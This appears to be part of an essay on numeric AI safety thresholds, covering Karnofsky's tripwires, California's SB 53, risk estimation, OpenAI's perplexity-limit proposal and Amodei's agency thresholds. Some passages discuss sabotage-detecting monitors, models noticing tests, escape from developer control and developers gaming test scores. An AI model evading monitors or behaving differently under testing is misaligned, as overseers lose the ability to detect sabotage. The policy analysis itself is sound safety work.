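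### Easy tests that lead to hard ones

*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) uses low scores to decide when a developer can skip expensive tests. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, describes six tripwires, which are abilities so dangerous that a company must have strong safeguards ready by the time a model has them, and must delay development if necessary. One is the ability to talk an amateur through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe. Another is the ability to automate AI research or speed it up dramatically.

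He then pairs each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that people could in principle run within a year or so, even if it would be slow and costly. For the weapons tripwire, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon. The trial with novices came fairly close to this, and it took eight weeks.

Developers would therefore start with cheaper tests that any model able to pass the limit eval should also pass. A model that can't answer written questions about growing viruses, for example, is unlikely to guide an amateur through the work, so the developer can stop testing. If the model passes, the developer needs a harder test. If it passes even the limit eval, Karnofsky thinks people should arguably assume a strong possibility that it has the dangerous ability, because no remaining practical test could show otherwise.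 Doubt at that point counts against the developer, as the Beijing signatories wanted.

False alarms do little harm under this scheme, as under Magic's rule, because a harmless model that passes an easy test only has to take a harder one. But each early test also gives a dangerous model another chance to avoid the limit eval. Suppose a dangerous model passes each of three early tests 95% of the time. It passes all three about 86% of the time (0.95³), so in roughly one case in seven nobody runs the limit eval. A developer that wants to avoid a halt has to hold down only one score, and it can choose the cheapest test, which will probably get the least scrutiny. Drafters could reduce this risk by requiring a limit eval once a year regardless of the early results.

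The easy tests also filter out fewer models than they did in 2024. Karnofsky wrote then that they worked because models that did badly on them were far from the tripwires under most possible interpretations, but he expected this to stop working as models improved. Leading models now outscore experts on several sets of biology questions, so most new frontier models would go straight to the more demanding tests. A developer can still use the scheme to decide what to do next, but it no longer saves much work.

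Karnofsky's criteria for choosing tripwires bring back some of the vagueness. He looked for threats with a "nontrivial likelihood" of a catastrophe that costs over $100 billion, or a "substantial likelihood" of one that costs over $10 billion. If the two criteria describe the same expected loss, a "substantial" likelihood is ten times a "nontrivial" one, but the words could still mean 10% and 1%, or 1% and 0.1%. He accepts that judgements about likelihood and tolerable risk will always play a large role.

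### Fifty people, but how likely?

California's SB 53 has a similar gap. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

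A death toll has a clearer meaning than a benchmark score, and a developer can't change it by choosing a different test harness. But the deaths haven't happened yet, so the developer has to estimate how likely they are, and the law doesn't specify how likely they must be for the risk to count as "material".

Suppose a developer thinks its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone kill 100 people, and the same chance of helping someone start a pandemic that kills 10 million. Expected deaths are 0.1 a year in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The definition treats the two risks alike because both outcomes involve more than 50 deaths. A company could call both risks immaterial by arguing that 1 in 1,000 is a small chance.

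The words "single incident" leave a second gap. If a model carries out 100 separate cyberattacks that each do $50 million in damage, the total is $5 billion, but no single attack comes near the threshold.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, though it doesn't require anyone to halt development. Developers of these models with revenues above $500 million a year must publish and follow a framework that sets their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The state has chosen the amount of harm, and each company decides which capabilities would make that harm likely.

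In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could specify a mandatory risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its main safety policy, and concludes that companies will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". That may be a little harsh, since a company can have good reasons to legally promise less than it hopes to do, but a state can only fine it for breaking those legal promises.

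### Calculating the chance of harm

Legislators could replace "material" with a figure, such as a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, if people agreed on how to calculate it. Engineers have calculated such probabilities for reactors since 1975, when the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study that broke a reactor accident down into smaller failures, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates. Jackson and colleagues compare two methods that could do something similar for AI.

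The first is based on scenarios. Researchers choose a way someone could misuse AI, break it into steps, and estimate how likely people are to complete each step without AI. Then they estimate how a new model would change those estimates.

For example, suppose 20 groups a year try to cause more than $1 billion in damage with a cyberattack on an electricity company. Each has a 20% chance of getting into the company's network, then a 10% chance of reaching its control systems, then a 25% chance of doing major damage. The chance that an attempt succeeds is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.005, so 20 attempts a year lead to an average of 0.1 successful attacks a year, or one a decade.

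A panel of experts then looks at a new model's scores on hacking tests. They judge that the model would double the chance of success at each of the first two steps and encourage ten more groups to try. The chance that an attempt succeeds rises to 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02, so 30 attempts a year lead to six successful attacks a decade. If a treaty halts training at three successful attacks a decade, training stops because the estimate is above that limit.

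A second panel sees the same scores and agrees about the ten extra groups, but thinks the two chances would rise only to 30% and 12%. It estimates 2.7 attacks a decade, so training continues. Both panels' guesses are reasonable, and better hacking tests might not show which is right, because the number of attacks also depends on what real attackers would do with the model. Multiplying the estimates makes such disagreements larger. If four of them could each be wrong by a factor of two, the result could be wrong by a factor of 16 in either direction.

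The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of events in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. The diagram can show that a group skilled enough to get into the company's network is also more likely to reach the controls, a kind of connection that simpler models often miss. Researchers can also update the diagram when new evidence arrives.

Suppose nobody is sure whether the new model has the hacking ability that the first panel assumed. If it does, there will be six attacks a decade, and if it doesn't, there will be one. Before testing, the experts think there is a 20% chance that it has the ability. The model then passes a test that 90% of models with the ability would pass, and 15% of models without it. Out of 100 models like this one, 18 would have the ability and pass (90% of 20), and 12 would pass without it (15% of 80). The chance that this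 model has the ability is therefore 18 in 30, or 60%. The expected number of attacks is 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 1 = 4 a decade, so training stops.

Experts who started at 5% instead of 20% would reach 24% after the same test and expect 2.2 attacks a decade, so training would continue. The decision changes at a starting guess of 10%. The calculation is still useful because it shows both sides what they disagree about. They can check how often earlier models with similar scores turned out to have the ability, rather than argue about what "material" means.

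Jackson and colleagues report, however, that well-calibrated estimates are hard to get from experts. (An expert is well calibrated if events to which she gives a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time.) For example, the experts who forecast the results of the trial with novices greatly overestimated how many people would finish.

Another problem is that the reactor methods rely on people being able to list in advance the ways a system might fail, which Jackson and colleagues think isn't possible for general-purpose AI. A risk model that leaves out the most dangerous scenario will produce a low, precise-looking figure, which may reassure people more than an admission that the risk is unknown. A developer could lower the figure by choosing which scenarios to include, so someone else should choose them.

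### OpenAI's first limit

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed stopping development at a numerical limit and restarting it on a judgement. Pachocki's essay of 22 November calls for developers to agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit not to cross them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches "a certain concrete milestone".

Eight days later, Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing.

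Perplexity has an exact definition. Testers show the model a text it hasn't seen, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. They record the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, take the logarithm, average over the text and reverse the sign. The result is log-perplexity, the figure that OpenAI publishes. With natural logarithms, which are usual, GPT-3.5's 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%. For GPT-4 the probability is 40%. A log-perplexity of 0.76, the level at which OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, corresponds to 47%, and the range of 0.68 to 0.70, where Pachocki expects more surprises, corresponds to about 50%.

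Developers can forecast log-perplexity fairly well, unlike most test scores. The 2023 GPT-4 technical report describes how OpenAI predicted the model's final log-perplexity on the company's internal code from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. An agency could therefore estimate beforehand whether a run would cross the limit, and watch the figure fall during training. This solves much of the problem with the word "expected" in PauseAI's proposal.

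It doesn't help anyone choose the limit. If a dangerous ability appears at 0.72, a limit of 0.70 comes too late.

Pachocki concedes that the score misses gains from reasoning, and this gap is large. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, a far more capable model released almost three years later. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score might have allowed almost all of that progress. The comparison is a little uncertain because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during that period. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores may explain the shape of the chart.

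Mowshowitz also collects more favourable reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. Another METR employee, who posts as Tenobrus and was speaking personally, was less sure that it was exactly the right one but thought it much better than computation alone, since many recent gains come from using computation more efficiently. That seems right for gains in pretraining, the main training run on a huge collection of text. If a developer finds a way to train the same model with a third of the computation, the training run will fall below a FLOP limit, but the model's perplexity won't change.

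### Whose text, and whose tokens?

Log-perplexity depends on how a company divides text into tokens. If one company's tokens average three characters and another's average four, two models that predict text equally well could score 0.75 and 1.00. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports a warning from Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, that companies' scores are not directly comparable. He suggested measuring per byte of text instead, which would remove this problem.

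Microsoft could still publish a comparable score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, because it uses the same tokens as OpenAI, and OpenAI let it use the same test text. That text is OpenAI's internal code, and Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* relays the objection that outsiders can't verify figures based on it. A regulator would need its own text, which no developer had trained on.

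Developers could also make the score worse on purpose. If a developer mixed every prediction with a 10% share of random guessing, the log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, enough to move a model from 0.70 to 0.80, but the model's first choice for the next token would stay the same. An inspector could find and remove the random guesses with access to the model, but not from a reported score alone. The rule must also specify which version of the model to measure, because later training can change the score, and Pachocki admits that new methods can blur the line between pretraining and what comes after it.

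These problems with perplexity have plausible technical solutions, but the condition for going further is much less developed. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. A level-four version might require the monitor to find at least 990 of 1,000 acts of sabotage that independent testers have hidden in a model's work. A monitor could pass this test and still miss real sabotage, because OpenAI expects models to get better at noticing when people are testing them.

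Without such a test, developers would decide for themselves when monitoring was good enough, so the limit would guarantee only a pause of whatever length suited them.

Monitoring would not settle the proposal's larger question either. In a post reproduced by NDTV Profit, Altman wrote that society would soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable with AI becoming. Society can't use a perplexity score to set that limit, because the score measures how well a model predicts a text, and there is no agreed human score on the same scale.

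### Amodei's version

Amodei, who published his proposals for a law a few hours before Altman and Brockman published their essay, would give the decision to the state. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he prefers capability thresholds to limits on computation. The law would block the training or deployment of models above those thresholds unless safety had improved to match. A qualified agency would set the thresholds, and Amodei proposes no values for them.

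This removes the developer as judge, a clear improvement on OpenAI's version. But the agency would have to decide how much safety matches how much capability. Suppose a model is twice as good at finding software flaws, and its monitor catches 95% of planted sabotage instead of 90%, so it misses half as much sabotage as before. One official could call that a fair match, while another could reply that the more capable model will do more damage each time the monitor misses something.

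Amodei also proposes that developers wait an initial 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work. The agency could extend the wait. The 60-day minimum is more than four times the 14 days Anthropic has adopted for itself. Here too, an exact number of days is tied to an inexact condition, "much more capable", which the agency would presumably have to define.

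Some critics want a ban with no such conditions. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development infeasible and undesirable. His thresholds and OpenAI's limits could still produce a long halt if safety research went badly. A permanent ban would stay in force even if safety research improved.

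### Who can change the number?

Any of these numbers may turn out to be wrong, so the right to change them is part of the trigger. The arrangements differ a lot:

| Number | Who can change it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| The EU's 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object | They have three months to object, and can extend this to six |
| SB 53's 50 people and $1 billion | California's legislature | As long as a new law takes |
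| Capability thresholds in a company's SB 53 framework | The company | At any time, but it must publish its reasons within 30 days |
| OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit | Not stated | As confidence in safety grows |
| Amodei's proposed capability thresholds | A qualified agency | Not stated |

The EU's procedure is quick for lawmaking but slow compared with AI progress. If training efficiency triples every year, a computation limit has to fall by about 24% in three months, or 42% in six, to keep the same capability out of reach. A new EU figure could therefore be out of date by that much on the day it took effect. The Commission could allow for this by setting the figure lower than it needs to be on the day of the decision.

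SB 53's harm figures don't go out of date in this way, because 50 deaths are just as serious however a model is trained. The law's other numbers do go out of date, and by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers, though the legislature doesn't have to follow its advice.

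Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends frequent revision. He compares companies' early commitments to the first version of a product, which they release with known faults and then improve, and he warns that mature research on AI risk could easily take decades. He thinks critics who complain about a lack of rigour might do better to ask how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them.

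Waiting decades for better numbers would be a poor plan, but how often a policy is revised shows little unless people also check whether each revision made it stricter or looser. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it revised its policy in February 2026, and that revision would still count in its favour on a simple tally of updates. It would help if every revision listed the existing models that the old text would have stopped and the new text would not.

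A treaty could go further and allow only stricter revisions. That would prevent lobbyists from getting a limit raised, as they did with the export rules for chips. However, governments that know they can never relax a number will insist on a generous one at the start, and a limit set too strictly could never be corrected. A better rule would let one body tighten a limit immediately but require a vote, published evidence and a waiting period to relax it. MIRI's agreement requires the same consent from the United States and China whether a limit is tightened or relaxed.

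Developers are supposed to move past OpenAI's limits one after another, so those limits couldn't work under a rule that allows only stricter revisions. This need not be a weakness if developers agree on the milestone before they reach the limit. A company would then proceed because it had passed a test written, say, two years earlier, rather than because it now found the limit inconvenient.

Setting the spacing between successive limits would still require judgement. Log-perplexity can't fall to zero, because some of any text is impossible to predict, and Pachocki says nobody knows where the floor is. If the floor is 0.60, a model that improves from 0.80 to 0.70 halves its avoidable error, and improving to 0.65 halves it again. If the floor is 0.50, the first halving already takes the model to 0.65. Pachocki expects smaller gains in the score to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models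 approach the floor, so each limit should be closer to the last one, but nobody can yet calculate how much closer.
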